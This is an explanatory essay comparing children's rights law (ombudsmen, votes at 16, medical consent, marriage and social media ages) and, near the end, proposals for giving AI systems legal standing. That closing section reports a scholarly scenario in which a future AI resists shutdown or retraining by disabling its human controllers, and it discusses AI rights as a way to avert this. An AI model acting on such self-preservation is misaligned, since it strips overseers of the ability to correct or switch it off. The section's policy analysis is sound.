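Sweden did not create a public children's ombudsman until 1993. A government-appointed inquiry that began in 1998 gave the ombudsman a largely favorable review but raised concerns that the office was not independent enough of the government. In July 2002, a revised law gave the ombudsman the stronger powers it needed to obtain information. Public authorities must now tell the ombudsman, on request, what they are doing to uphold children's rights, and must attend meetings about it. Like its Norwegian counterpart, the Swedish office refers individual complaints elsewhere.

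England was the last of the four UK nations to create a children's commissioner. The Children Act 2004 required the commissioner to promote awareness of children's views and interests, a weaker duty than protecting their rights. John Dunford, a former head teacher, reviewed the office for the government in 2010. He found its impact disappointing, and thought this was partly due to its narrow legal role and doubts about its independence.

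The Children and Families Act 2014 adopted much of his advice. It made promoting and protecting children's rights the commissioner's main function, and the office took over the work of another official who looked after the interests of children in care. Commissioners now serve a single six-year term. Hjermann explains that Norway also moved to one six-year term, so that an ombudsman would not need to please the government to win a second. The English commissioner still cannot investigate an individual child's case, but can advise and assist children in care or living away from home.

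The power to demand information can matter even when the office cannot decide anything. In 2022 the English commissioner, Rachel de Souza, used it after police strip-searched a 15-year-old girl at her school in London. She obtained records showing that the Metropolitan Police had strip-searched 650 children between 2018 and 2020, with no appropriate adult present in almost a quarter of cases. An individual complaint could not have revealed how widespread the practice was.

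Scotland's commissioner, who began work in 2004, has the strongest powers of the four. A 2014 Act allowed the commissioner to investigate individual children's cases. A 2024 Act made the UN convention part of Scots law and let the commissioner bring or join court cases against public authorities that violate it.

| Country | Start of office | Role in an individual child's case | Notable power |
|---|---|---|---|
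| Norway | 1981 | Usually refers the child elsewhere | Entering institutions and obtaining confidential information |
| Sweden | 1993 | Refers the child elsewhere | Requiring authorities to report and attend meetings |
| England | 2005 | May assist children in care or living away from home, but not investigate | Obtaining information from public bodies |
| Scotland | 2004 | May investigate | Bringing or joining court cases |

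The Scottish power applies mainly to what authorities do under laws made by the Scottish Parliament. An earlier version of the Act went further, but the UK Supreme Court struck down parts of it in 2021 because they affected laws made at Westminster. Much of Scotland's school system still operates under a 1980 Westminster Act, so the commissioner cannot use the new power against many decisions about education, one of the subjects people most often bring to children's offices.

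In June 2025 a Scottish Parliament committee that had reviewed the country's growing number of commissioners recommended creating no more whose main job is advocacy, which it considered the work of elected politicians and charities. The recommendation left the existing children's commissioner in place, but it raises a fair question about why any group needs an official advocate. The UN committee argues that children need one partly because most of them cannot vote, so politicians have less reason to listen to them. In Scotland this argument is now weaker for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can vote in Scottish elections.

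### Complaints to the United Nations

Since April 2014 a child, a group of children or someone acting for them has also been able to complain directly to the UN committee that a country has violated their rights under the convention. The country must have accepted the procedure, and the children must normally have tried its courts or complaints bodies first. The committee's conclusions are not legally binding, but the government must respond to them.

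Sixteen children, including the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg, used the procedure in 2019 to complain about the greenhouse gas emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. In 2021 the committee accepted that a country could be responsible for harm its emissions caused to children abroad. But it rejected the complaint because the children had not gone to national courts first. They had argued that suing in five countries would take too long and had little chance of success.

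About fifty countries have accepted the procedure. The United Kingdom has not, and Norway's government recommended against accepting it in 2016. Children in these two countries can have an ombudsman who monitors compliance with the convention, but they cannot take their own complaints to the committee that interprets it.

### Who contacts the offices

Children make few of the complaints these offices receive. Sedletzki found that in Europe less than 10 percent of complaints came directly from children, and in some places the share was much lower. In Washington State, an ombudsman for families and children received roughly 1,000 complaints a year from 2007 to 2009. Children made between 1 and 3 percent of them, while parents and other relatives made more than 70 percent.

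These figures leave out children who contact an office without making a formal complaint, as many of Norway's young callers did. The Norwegian, Swedish and Finnish offices hear from thousands of people a year, including children. Still, the figures show that children rarely begin a case themselves, even though every office in the UNICEF study accepted complaints from them.

Some children may not complain because they do not know the office exists. Rules can also discourage complaints. Irish law required a parent's or guardian's permission before the ombudsman could pursue a child's complaint, which could prevent a child from complaining about that parent or guardian. The Irish office reduced this problem by interpreting the rule to let children choose an adult they trusted.

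A low share of complaints from children themselves is not always a failure, since a toddler can only complain through an adult. But adults have their own interests. Uganda's human rights commission, for example, accepts family cases, and most of the complaints it receives are about child support. These disputes are usually between the parents, even though the money is for the child.

Complaints about schools are common in every region and concern violence, expulsions and children without a school place. Offices also receive complaints about abuse at home, bullying, custody, long detention and access to health care.

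Some offices also ask children for their views instead of waiting for complaints. Norway's ombudsman meets "expert groups" of young people, a practice Ellingsen studied from the staff's point of view. Hjermann says the office uses children's experiences when it sets priorities. In England, more than half a million children answered the commissioner's survey in 2021. These methods reach children who would never file a complaint, but the adults running them choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

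### Corporal punishment and circumcision

Norway's ban on corporal punishment, including by parents, is the office's best-known success. When Flekkøy took office, many Norwegians were furious that anyone would challenge parents' right to discipline their children as they wished. Hjermann writes that years of campaigning by the ombudsman and others changed enough minds for politicians to pass the ban, which took effect in 1987. *Child Advocacy in Norway* (Flekkoy, 1989) also lists the ban among the office's achievements.

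Both accounts come from former ombudsmen, and the ban might have come without the office. Norway had removed parents' legal defense for mild physical punishment in 1972, nine years before Flekkøy's appointment. Sweden banned corporal punishment in 1979 and Finland in 1983, both long before they had public ombudsmen for children. Still, the office probably brought the Norwegian ban forward, or at least made it easier to pass.

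The campaign against circumcising boys failed. Two Norwegian ombudsmen argued that nobody should circumcise a boy for non-medical reasons without his consent, and proposed a minimum age of 16, when Norwegians can consent to medical treatment. Critics accused them of disrespecting Jewish and Muslim traditions. In 2014 parliament instead passed a law requiring a doctor to perform or supervise ritual circumcision. Circumcising babies was still legal when Hjermann wrote in 2020, although he hoped that public opinion would eventually change.

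The failure is easier to interpret than the success because the ombudsmen asked for a specific rule and parliament chose a different one. An elected politician would have risked losing votes by raising the subject. An independent ombudsman could repeat an unpopular argument for years, but had no way to make parliament agree.

The failed circumcision proposal was closer to child liberationism than the ban that passed, because it would have let boys decide for themselves at 16 instead of leaving the decision to their parents. The ban protects children from violence but doesn't give them any new decision to make. Holt would have objected to the age limit but recognized the principle that people should decide what happens to their own bodies.

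### Why effects are hard to attribute

The ban on corporal punishment illustrates a general problem that Sedletzki describes. Many people and organizations contribute to a policy change, so it is hard to isolate what each did. Laws can take longer to change than an evaluation lasts. Offices also revise their goals as circumstances change, so an evaluator may judge them by a plan they have abandoned.

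Comparing countries with and without a children's ombudsman does not show what effect the office has. Governments that already care about children's rights are more likely to create an ombudsman, and more likely to pass laws that help children even without one.

Individual cases are easier to trace. In Zambia, parents complained to the human rights commission after a school expelled their child. The commission investigated and made recommendations, and the education ministry then asked the school to take the student back. In Mauritius, parents objected to a phone company's text-messaging service aimed at teenagers. The children's ombudsperson took the matter to several ministries, and the company stopped under-18s from using the service. Both interventions were followed by prompt results, but the cases are weak evidence of how well the offices usually perform, because offices tend to publish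 their successes.

The share of recommendations that governments accept would be a more systematic measure, but very few of the offices that Sedletzki reviewed had an effective system for monitoring their own work, so no reliable acceptance rate exists across countries. According to the foreword to the UNICEF study, governments and parliaments "too often" leave recommendations unattended, but it gives no number. Even an accurate rate could mislead, because an office could raise it by recommending only what ministers already planned to do. Strong recommendations may also take decades to succeed. A campaign against corporal punishment in Norway, for example, would have counted as a failure after its first five years.

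The evaluations have limitations. The Norwegian committee of 1995 concluded that the office had helped put children on the political agenda and had improved their legal position, particularly in institutions, in schools and among refugees. It relied on expert judgment and had no comparison to show what would have happened without the office. People and governments with a stake in the model were also closely involved in evaluating it. Trond Waage, one of the committee's five members, later became ombudsman and initiated the UNICEF study, which Norway and Sweden mainly funded. These ties do not make the findings wrong, and both reports contain criticism.

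The Norwegian committee also advised future ombudsmen to act less as public critics, or "chastisers," and more as advisers. One reason for caution about this advice is that the ministry that appointed the committee controls the ombudsman's budget and is a natural target of the office's criticism. These offices can rarely force anyone to act, so public criticism is often their strongest form of pressure. Serbia's ombudsman investigated discrimination against a Roma girl at school, and nobody followed up on his recommendations until a television program took up the case.

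### Cohen's child agents

In liberationist writing, the closest proposal to an ombudsman is the "child agent" in Howard Cohen's *Equal Rights for Children* (1980). Cohen argued that a person can hold a right without having every ability needed to use it. Adults who do not understand the law borrow a lawyer's knowledge, and children could borrow the capacities of agents who would advise them and help them exercise their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* objects that if the child must follow the agent's advice, the agent is really deciding, and if the child may ignore it, the agent does not make up for the child's lack of judgment. It adds that a child who can tell good advice from bad does not need an agent. This last claim goes too far, because patients often recognize good medical advice that they could never have worked out themselves, and Gillick competence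 depends on that ability. The objection is stronger for a four-year-old, who may be unable to judge any advice. The review *Howard Cohen, Equal Rights for Children* (1981) raises a legal objection. Cohen assumed that children's rights would oblige agents to serve them, but English and American law contains few rights that require other people to do something for the holder, and most of those are within the family.

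Like Cohen's agent, an ombudsman brings an adult's knowledge and access to a child's problem. Hjermann writes that ministers seldom decline a meeting with the Norwegian ombudsman, and few children could arrange one themselves. The main difference is who gives the instructions. Noggle, in *Special Agents*, points out that adults can ignore a lawyer's advice or dismiss the lawyer, whereas children can do neither with their parents. A child's relationship with an ombudsman falls between these two. Unlike a parent, the ombudsman cannot give the child orders, but the child cannot choose or dismiss the ombudsman or direct the office's work. Norway's permission rule lets a child object when an adult asks for help on the child's behalf, but the ombudsman may override the objection, and the rule gives the child no way to make the ombudsman act.

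*How Should Children Be Heard?* (2003), by the philosopher Harry Brighouse, distinguishes authoritative views from consultative ones. A person's view is authoritative if their own statement of it settles what they contribute to a decision, even if the decision goes against them. Votes are authoritative in this sense, so an official counting an Austrian 16-year-old's ballot may not change it on the grounds that another party would serve her better. A view is consultative if the person has a right to express it but others decide how much weight it deserves. What children tell an ombudsman is consultative at two stages, since the ombudsman decides whether to pass it on and the government then decides whether to act.

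The office therefore gives children a better hearing from the adults who decide for them, but it does not meet the liberationist demand that children make their own decisions. Holt would probably have seen the ombudsman as another of the professional helpers he distrusted. But the office has less power over children than he feared, because it can't take them from their parents or make them accept its help. It also has little to offer a child who wants to escape adult authority altogether.

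In Scots law, a child's solicitor is closer to Cohen's agent than the commissioner is. A person under 16 can instruct a solicitor in a civil case if they have a general understanding of what that means. The solicitor must follow the child's instructions, and the child can dismiss the solicitor. Since July 2024 a child in Scotland has also been able to sue a public authority for violating rights under the UN convention, within the same limits that apply to the commissioner. A baby cannot instruct anyone, so only adults who act without instructions, such as a parent or an ombudsman, can represent the baby's interests.

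## Which demands the law took up, altered or refused

No country has given people "of whatever age" everything Holt asked for under any of his eleven headings. Where lawmakers and judges met a demand, they usually added a minimum age, a test of understanding or a court's approval.

| Holt's demand | Outcome | Example from current law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment by the law | Partly taken up | American children facing confinement have many adult safeguards, but cities may impose curfews on minors alone |
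| The vote | Taken up, but only from 16 | Austria, Brazil and Scotland |
| Legal responsibility | Altered | US judges can send some teenagers to adult criminal courts, whether or not they want adult status |
| Paid work | Refused on adult terms | Britain's legal minimum wage is lower at 16 than at 21 |
| Privacy | Altered | Competent under-16s in England can get confidential medical advice |
| Financial independence | Mostly refused | American minors can cancel most contracts they sign |
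| Control of one's education | Refused | England requires education or training until 18 |
| Travel and leaving home | Refused | Texas police must return a missing 17-year-old to the parents |
| A state income | Refused | Britain's main income benefit normally starts at 18 |
| Choosing a guardian | Refused | Under a US model statute, only the adult can ask a court to recognize the relationship |
| Anything else an adult may do | Refused as a general rule | Many places let minors consent to some medical treatment |

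### The refusals

British 16-year-olds can take paid jobs, but their minimum wage is lower than an adult's. Since April 2026 the minimum has been £12.71 an hour for workers of 21 and over and £8.00 for those of 16 and 17, according to the UK government's *National Living Wage increases to £12.71 per hour* (2026). The younger workers' minimum is 37 percent lower even if they do the same work. Children below school leaving age have no minimum wage, as Business Wales' *National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage rates 2026* explains. The lower rate may help teenagers get hired, but it conflicts with Holt's demand for equal treatment by the law.

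Bolivia went further toward Holt's position. Unatsbo, a union of child and adolescent workers, wanted no minimum age for independent work and a minimum of 12 for other jobs. After its members demonstrated, a leading senator agreed to consider changing a bill that kept the minimum at 14, according to Human Rights Watch, which urged the government to reject the union's proposals. The resulting 2014 law let children aged 10 and 11 work for themselves, and let those aged 12 and 13 work for others with permission from their parents and a local office. It also gave working children protections similar to those of adults, according to the economists Lakdawala, Martínez and Vera-Cossio. Applicants had to show that the child was working voluntarily.

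Bolivia's constitutional court struck down the exceptions for ten-year-olds in 2017. In December 2018 President Evo Morales signed a law that ended the remaining exceptions for children of 12 and 13, according to the US Department of Labor's *2018 Findings on the Worst Forms of Child Labor*. D+C reported that legislators did not consult the working children who had campaigned for the 2014 law. Children under 14 lost their legal protections along with their right to work, so any who kept working were less protected, at least on paper, than under the 2014 law.

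Most minors also lack the right to leave home. In *More than the Vote* (2020), the law professor Katharine Silbaugh cites a ruling by the Texas attorney general that police must return a missing 17-year-old to his or her parents, and that picking the teenager up to do so does not violate the Constitution. Cynthia Snyder could leave her parents in 1975 only because a court approved. Scotland, by contrast, lets 16-year-olds live where they like.

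A child who wants a different guardian faces a higher barrier. American parents have a constitutional right to control who spends time with their children, but courts make narrow exceptions for "de facto parents," adults who have already acted as the child's parent. Under the Uniform Parentage Act of 2017, a model statute for the states, such an adult must prove seven things by clear and convincing evidence. Holt asked only for mutual consent, but the model statute requires an existing bond, which a child may be unable to form if the parents control all outside contact.

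Universal Credit, a benefit for people with little or no income, is Britain's nearest equivalent to the state income Holt wanted. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds can claim it only in particular circumstances, such as having no parental support or being responsible for a child. Governments mostly expect parents to support minors. This gives children a claim to food and housing but no money they control, and it makes leaving home harder.

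England has moved away from Holt's position on schooling. He wanted children to choose whether to attend school, although parents could still express a strong wish, as the Natural Child Project's *The Right to Control One's Learning* records. When he wrote, English pupils could leave at 16. Since 2015 they have had to stay in education or training until 18, though the authorities do not punish those who drop out. Holt later became a leading advocate of home education, which is now legal throughout the United States, but the decision belongs to the parents.

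Silbaugh argues for refusals of this kind on the ground that minor status also restrains the people who deal with minors. This reason does not depend on how well teenagers think. An American minor can hold a company to a contract, but the company usually can't hold the minor to it, which discourages businesses from taking advantage of inexperienced customers. Most states that have considered the question also refuse to enforce waivers in which a minor gives up the right to sue a recreation business for injuries. Treating children as adults in law would remove these restrictions on companies as well as the restrictions on children.

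The protection can hurt minors, a problem Silbaugh plays down. A 17-year-old who needs to leave a bad home will struggle to find a landlord, because renting to a tenant who can cancel the lease is risky. Courts make exceptions for necessities, but few landlords would want to depend on one.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Form of the right | Who can override it | Who pushed for it | How many used it | Reversed? |
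|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consent, England and Wales | Competence test under 16, age line at 16 | Courts, and perhaps parents if the minor refuses treatment | The health department | Unknown; school nurses rarely rely on it | For ten months in 1984–85 |
| Medical consent, United States | Competence test, plus age lines for some services | Courts, mainly if the minor refuses treatment | Hospitals and doctors defending lawsuits; health officials | Unknown, apart from judicial bypass | In part, in several states |
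| Vote, Austria | Age line | Nobody | Social Democrats, Greens and youth groups | 64% of those eligible in Vienna in 2010 | No |
| Vote, Scotland | Age line | Nobody | Scottish National Party | 75% by their own account in 2014 | No |
| Vote, Brazil | Age line, with optional registration | Nobody | Student unions and left-wing parties | About 24% of the age group in 2026 | No |
| Ombudsman, Norway | Office | Ministers and parliament can ignore its advice | A government committee, following a charity's idea | Many calls, but few formal complaints from children in Europe | No |

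Under the competence tests, a young patient's decision can be overridden, but a 16-year-old's vote cannot, partly for practical reasons. Somebody has to judge whether a patient is competent, and a court can review that judgment. Officials cannot reopen a secret ballot to check whether a 16-year-old chose sensibly.

The voting reforms have also lasted better than minors' power to consent in some US states. Young voters could punish a party that took away their vote, but they are such a small part of the electorate that this is unlikely to be the main reason. Parents probably matter more, because they lose some control over a daughter who receives treatment in secret but very little over one who votes. Young people can still lose the vote, as they did when Iran raised its voting age from 15 to 18 in 2007.

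Whether young people campaign for a right does not reliably predict what happens to it. Brazilian students kept the vote, but Bolivia's working children lost the right to work. No child was a party to the Gillick case, which produced one of the strongest rights in the table. Silbaugh complains that adults also run much of the American campaign for votes at 16, mainly to raise turnout. In Brookline, Massachusetts, adults wrote and sponsored the proposal that the town meeting approved by 142 votes to 71 in 2019. Young people took no visible part until the night of the vote.

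### Why some demands succeeded

Some demands may have succeeded because they served another public aim. Health policy explains much of the law on confidential contraception and on treatment for sexually transmitted infections, and many supporters of votes at 16 hope to raise turnout. Brazil's voting reform fits this explanation worst. Its supporters argued mainly that young people were mature enough to vote, and an optional vote that requires early registration is a poor way to raise turnout. The explanation is also too flexible, because almost any reform serves some public aim. Letting children work legally, for example, could raise the incomes of poor families, yet Bolivia stopped allowing it for younger children.

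Another possibility is that lawmakers grant rights when a mistake would do little harm or would be diluted by many other people's decisions. This explains voting at sixteen well, since one badly chosen vote hardly ever changes a result. It also fits children's ombudsmen, because ministers can ignore their bad advice. It fits medical decisions in Scotland worst, because a capable 16-year-old there can refuse life-saving treatment, and a mistaken refusal falls entirely on that person and may be fatal. It also doesn't explain why parents and officials still make most of the decisions about schooling, even though a pupil who chooses the wrong school can often change again.

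The third explanation is that adults agree to a right when they keep the power to make the final decision. English judges can overrule a 17-year-old patient, and a children's ombudsman cannot make binding decisions. Voting fits this explanation least well, because no adult can change a young person's ballot. Adults outnumber young voters by about 30 to 1, but if outvoting them counts as making the final decision, this explanation is much the same as the dilution explanation.

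The second and third explanations explain the cases better together than separately. In most of the cases, either a mistake does little harm or an adult can prevent it. Scottish patients of 16 and 17 are still an exception, probably because they gained the right to refuse treatment as part of a general legal capacity that begins at 16. Elsewhere lawmakers considered medical consent more on its own. But a rule that either of two conditions can satisfy is easy to fit to so few cases, so this one summarizes the pattern and is only weak evidence of its cause.

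Cost also seems to have influenced which demands the law refused. If judges had to approve each child's departure from home, adults would still make the final decision, but someone would have to house and support the child for years. Letting children choose a guardian or receive a state income would also require years of support, whereas letting them vote costs taxpayers almost nothing.

### Ages that have risen

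Holt expected the law to open adult rights to young people step by step, but several protective ages have gone up instead.

On February 27, 2023, the minimum age for marriage in England and Wales rose from 16 to 18. The change also covers ceremonies with no legal force, and anyone who causes a child to marry can go to prison for up to seven years, according to the UK government's *Legal age of marriage in England and Wales rises to 18* (2023). In 2018, only 147 opposite-sex marriages involved someone aged 16 or 17. The government wanted to prevent forced marriage, because the old requirement of parental consent gave little protection when the parents were applying the pressure. The law also stops 17-year-olds who freely want to marry. Scotland kept its minimum age of 16, according to New Law Journal's *Weddings outlawed for those below age of majority* (2023).

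Governments have moved faster on social media. Australia banned under-16s from major platforms in December 2025. Perrino's *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (2026) reports that by October 2026 eleven countries had passed or implemented national age restrictions and more than 60 were formally exploring them. The OECD's *The push for social media age restrictions is spreading fast* (2026) reports that all the laws enacted by April had set the age at 16. In September the European Union proposed a ban for children under 13 and limited, supervised access until 15, according to Vanguard's *Countries move to ban social media for children* (2026).

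Laws of this kind may not change much in practice. More than 80 percent of Australian under-16s kept using social media accounts in the first few months of the ban, Perrino reports. Only 7 percent of Australian children said they had used a VPN, which can hide a person's location, to get around it. Some young people use easier methods, such as drawing on a mustache to fool an age check. Malaysia postponed its ban until January 2027 after companies declined to carry out the identity checks.

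The English marriage law and the Australian ban take a decision away from parents as well as children, because neither lets a parent make an exception. Hafen had warned that power taken from parents passes to the state, although he meant laws that gave children more freedom. Brazil left parents a larger role. Since March 2026, its law has required minors under 16 to link their accounts to a legal guardian, according to The Standard's *From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access*.

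Britain plans to raise the minimum age for some social media apps to 16 while lowering the voting age to 16. ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026) reports that the ban on under-16s will cover apps such as Snapchat and TikTok and start in spring 2027. Some livestreaming will be off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Cambrian News' *Teen angst* (2026). If Parliament also passes the voting bill in its present form, 14-year-olds will be able to register to vote while they are still barred from those apps.

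### Silbaugh's warning about the vote

Silbaugh accepts that 16-year-olds are capable of voting and that giving them the vote would probably raise turnout, but she objects that it could harm the young voters themselves.

One objection to lowering the voting age to 16 is that it would expose children to political campaigns. American law lets parents stop military recruiters from contacting a child under 18, and regulators treat marketing nicotine to minors as an unfair practice. But tobacco companies and defense contractors also have political interests, and if 16-year-olds could vote, these companies would have a reason to target them with political messages. The government could not easily restrict those messages, because the Constitution protects political speech especially strongly. Parents would find it harder to manage what reached their children.

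Lowering the voting age would give campaigns a stronger motive to seek out teenagers, but teenagers already see a great deal of political material with the age at 18. In Silbaugh's example, people on far-right websites won over a 13-year-old boy even though he could not vote.

She also warns that the vote would lead to a lower age of majority, the age at which a person becomes a legal adult. The Twenty-Sixth Amendment gave Americans the vote at 18 in 1971. Most of its supporters avoided the question of majority, and a member of Congress who tried to lower both ages together failed. Soon afterward 44 states reduced the age of majority to 18, most from 21. People aged 18 to 20 lost the right to their parents' support and to foster care. Child welfare groups have spent years trying to win some of that help back, and by 2020 twenty-eight states were using federal money to offer it.

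Silbaugh also cites women's suffrage. After Nevada gave women the vote, its supreme court ruled in 1918 that they could also serve on grand juries, although the state constitutional amendment on suffrage did not mention juries. She argues that people treat the vote as the mark of full citizenship and adjust other laws to match. If 16-year-olds could vote, a prosecutor who wanted to try one as an adult, or a lender who wanted to sign one to a loan, would have a powerful new argument.

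Supporters of voting at 16 reply that the law can set a different age for each purpose. The American campaign Vote16USA points out that most states allow driving at 16 and drinking at 21, and says each limit "should be considered on its own merits." The research on maturity also supports setting different ages, because unhurried reasoning develops before self-control. Silbaugh calls the campaign's reply "a declaration, not a plan." She regards driving as a limited permission that leaves a teenager a minor in every other respect, whereas voting affects how people see the teenager's overall status.

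Silbaugh's history shows that the voting age and the age of majority can fall together, but not that lowering the first caused the second to fall. England lowered both from 21 to 18 through separate Acts in 1969, which suggests that changing attitudes toward young adults could have affected both. Her article also gives evidence that legal ages can change separately, since American reformers have raised the age limits for juvenile courts and marriage in some states without raising the voting age.

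The countries that adopted votes at 16 have not followed the pattern she fears. Austria's age of majority is still 18, nineteen years after it lowered the voting age. Brazil gave 16-year-olds the vote in 1988, when its age of majority was 21, and kept that age until a new civil code lowered it to 18 in 2003. Scotland gave 16-year-olds full legal capacity in 1991, long before it gave them the vote. In 2024, after votes at 16 were well established, it stopped sending anyone under 18 to a young offenders' institution.

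Online protections have also grown in places that let 16-year-olds vote. Brazil has new rules on linked accounts, and Austria is preparing a ban for under-14s, according to Vanguard. But these protections cover only children below the voting age, so they are weaker evidence about 16- and 17-year-olds than Austria's unchanged age of majority.

Brazil also provides some support for Silbaugh. In 2015 its lower house voted to let courts try 16- and 17-year-olds as adults for certain serious crimes, but the proposal stalled in the Senate. João Agripino had argued in 1987 that anyone fit to vote was fit to answer for a crime, and once 16-year-olds could vote, supporters of harsher treatment could use that argument. Silbaugh also worries that police and prosecutors will see 16-year-old voters as more grown-up. This is harder to check, because officials can treat teenagers more harshly without any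 change in the law.

Governments have only partly dealt with the risk from campaigns. The British bill would limit who can see the details of people who register before 16, but this protects those too young to vote, and Silbaugh is mainly concerned about the new voters. *Votes at 16*, the government's policy paper, promises 16- and 17-year-olds the same rights as other voters, with safeguards in line with those for adults.

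Lowering the voting age can weaken young people's protection from targeted political advertising in the European Union. Since October 2025, EU rules have barred campaigns from using personal data to target online political advertisements at people at least a year below their country's voting age. The protection therefore ends at about 15 in Austria, where the voting age is 16, and at about 17 where it is 18. The practical difference is smaller than these ages suggest, because another EU law bars online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling.

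## What the record suggests for legal standing for AI systems

Some lawyers and philosophers want to give AI systems legal standing, meaning any status that would make a system's own interests or decisions count in law. In the narrow sense, standing is the ability to have a claim heard in court. Like children's rights, standing in the broad sense could be granted in parts, and someone could support one part without supporting the others.

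| Step | What an AI system would gain | Closest case among children |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from abuse | People may not mistreat it, but it decides nothing | Norway's ban on corporal punishment |
| A representative | A person or office speaks for its interests | Children's ombudsmen |
| A limited power to refuse or contract | Some of its decisions bind other people | Gillick competence |
| A claim in court | A judge must hear its complaint | Scottish children's claims under the UN convention |
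| A vote | It helps to choose the government | Voting at 16 |

### Current rules and objections

A weak form of protection from abuse already exists, but only as a company rule. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned users from treating them with repeated and needless cruelty. The company said the ban covers only extreme cases in which the cruelty has "no discernible purpose" (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*). Users may still lose their temper, criticize the model or test it (Sood, 2026, *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*). The rule is enforced mainly by letting Claude end abusive conversations, which also gives it a small power to refuse. But Anthropic granted that power and can withdraw it, so the rule gives Claude essentially no legal standing.

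Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, opposes going further. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) lists him with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark among prominent people who fear that rights would stop humans from switching off a dangerous system.

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, an address to a Vatican meeting on AI, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools, not persons, because they have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. He also warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing a faceless entity. This warning would apply even if AI systems were conscious, since a company could hide behind them just as easily.

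Several US states have ruled out AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for artificial intelligence or ten other categories, including bodies of water, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In April, Tennessee's legislature sent the governor a bill that excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being," "life" and "natural person," according to AI Law Wiki (2026). *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a paper that opposes AI personhood, counts at least four states with explicit bans by November.

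Legislators have given different reasons for denying AI personhood. Cody Maynard of Oklahoma said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would," SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article that identifies Idaho's law as the country's first, quotes an Idaho legislator who did not want "our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences." Others worry about liability. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel wants the law to say that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability, James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

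A state can deal with liability more directly by specifying whom an injured person can sue, which a ban on AI personhood alone does not do. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill introduced in October 2026 that would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care.

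### Proposals for partial standing

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed case for giving AI systems legal powers, and it does not assume they have feelings. It considers a future system that can carry out long plans and has goals its owner does not share. Under current law the system is property, so the owner can switch it off or retrain it, and has good reason to. The system may then be able to achieve its goals only by disabling the people who control it, and people who foresee this have even more reason to act quickly. Both sides would do better with peace, but neither can rely on the other to keep it, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

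Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would help, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as systems became more powerful. They think rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages would work better, since both sides gain from each trade. A system might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. They contrast trade with a conflict that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 percent to each side, so each should prefer any peaceful division that gives it more than that.

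They acknowledge that this reasoning fails for a system so powerful that it could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. Property rights could help a weaker system reach that point. They would therefore combine the rights with duties, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They take no firm position on votes for AI systems, noting that foreign companies and immigrants can have secure contracts without being able to vote. They oppose rights to privacy, self-improvement and unsupervised copying.

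*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a type of corporation for such trade, called an "A-corp," that AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A digital certificate would show which actions were the corporation's own.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide up as it finds useful. Courts can already seize a ship to pay for the damage it causes, and New Zealand recognizes the Whanganui River as a legal person, although neither law describes the ship or river as conscious. An AI system could likewise be subject to penalties without having the right to vote.

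Leibo and colleagues compare owning an AI system with being its guardian. An owner may sell or destroy property, while a guardian must act for the ward's benefit, which is why guardianship gives children and the Whanganui River a limited personhood. But either arrangement can leave injured people without compensation if the owner or guardian persuades a court that they could not have foreseen what the system did. Both also fail if that person dies or cannot be found, leaving what Leibo and colleagues call an "orphan" AI. Courts appoint new guardians for orphaned children, and could do the same for an AI system they can locate. But a new guardian could not control a system that keeps running on computers nobody can trace.

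Alexander and Simon defend something close to an override. They argue that even if a future system had a right to continued existence, US law would let the authorities suspend it to protect human life, subject to regular review. Saving the system's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its current state would make the suspension reversible. They compare this to quarantine and pretrial detention, though a paused system might lose nothing, while a detained person loses part of a limited life. This is a good answer to the claim that rights and an off-switch are incompatible. It is less reassuring about speed, because a dangerous system could do great harm while lawyers argued about the evidence. A suspension that never ended would also be hard to distinguish from deletion. Alexander and Simon do not think any current system qualifies for such rights, and they do not recommend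 building one that would.

### An argument from the children's record

A supporter of gradual standing could reason as follows:

1. Lawmakers gave children some adult rights without deciding whether children should have all of them.
2. The harms that opponents predicted mostly did not appear.
3. AI systems are like children in the respects that made this possible.
4. Legislators can therefore try giving AI systems limited standing without first deciding whether they are persons.

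The record supports the claim that the law can grant some adult rights without granting them all. Austria let 16-year-olds vote and kept its age of majority at 18, and the judges in *Gillick* did not need a theory of equality to let some girls consent to contraception. But the question about children was narrower than the one about AI. Lawmakers and judges disagreed about which decisions children should make, while everyone accepted that children can suffer and that their interests count. Corporations are a better precedent for granting legal powers to something that may be unable to feel, or certainly is, but a supporter of AI standing who relies on them no longer needs the comparison with children.

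### The harms opponents predicted

Sixteen-year-olds turned out to vote in Vienna and Krems, and the economist David Paton found no sign that access to confidential contraception had changed the number of underage pregnancies. This is evidence against predictions of severe harm, but much of it comes from studies too small or too short to detect moderate harm.

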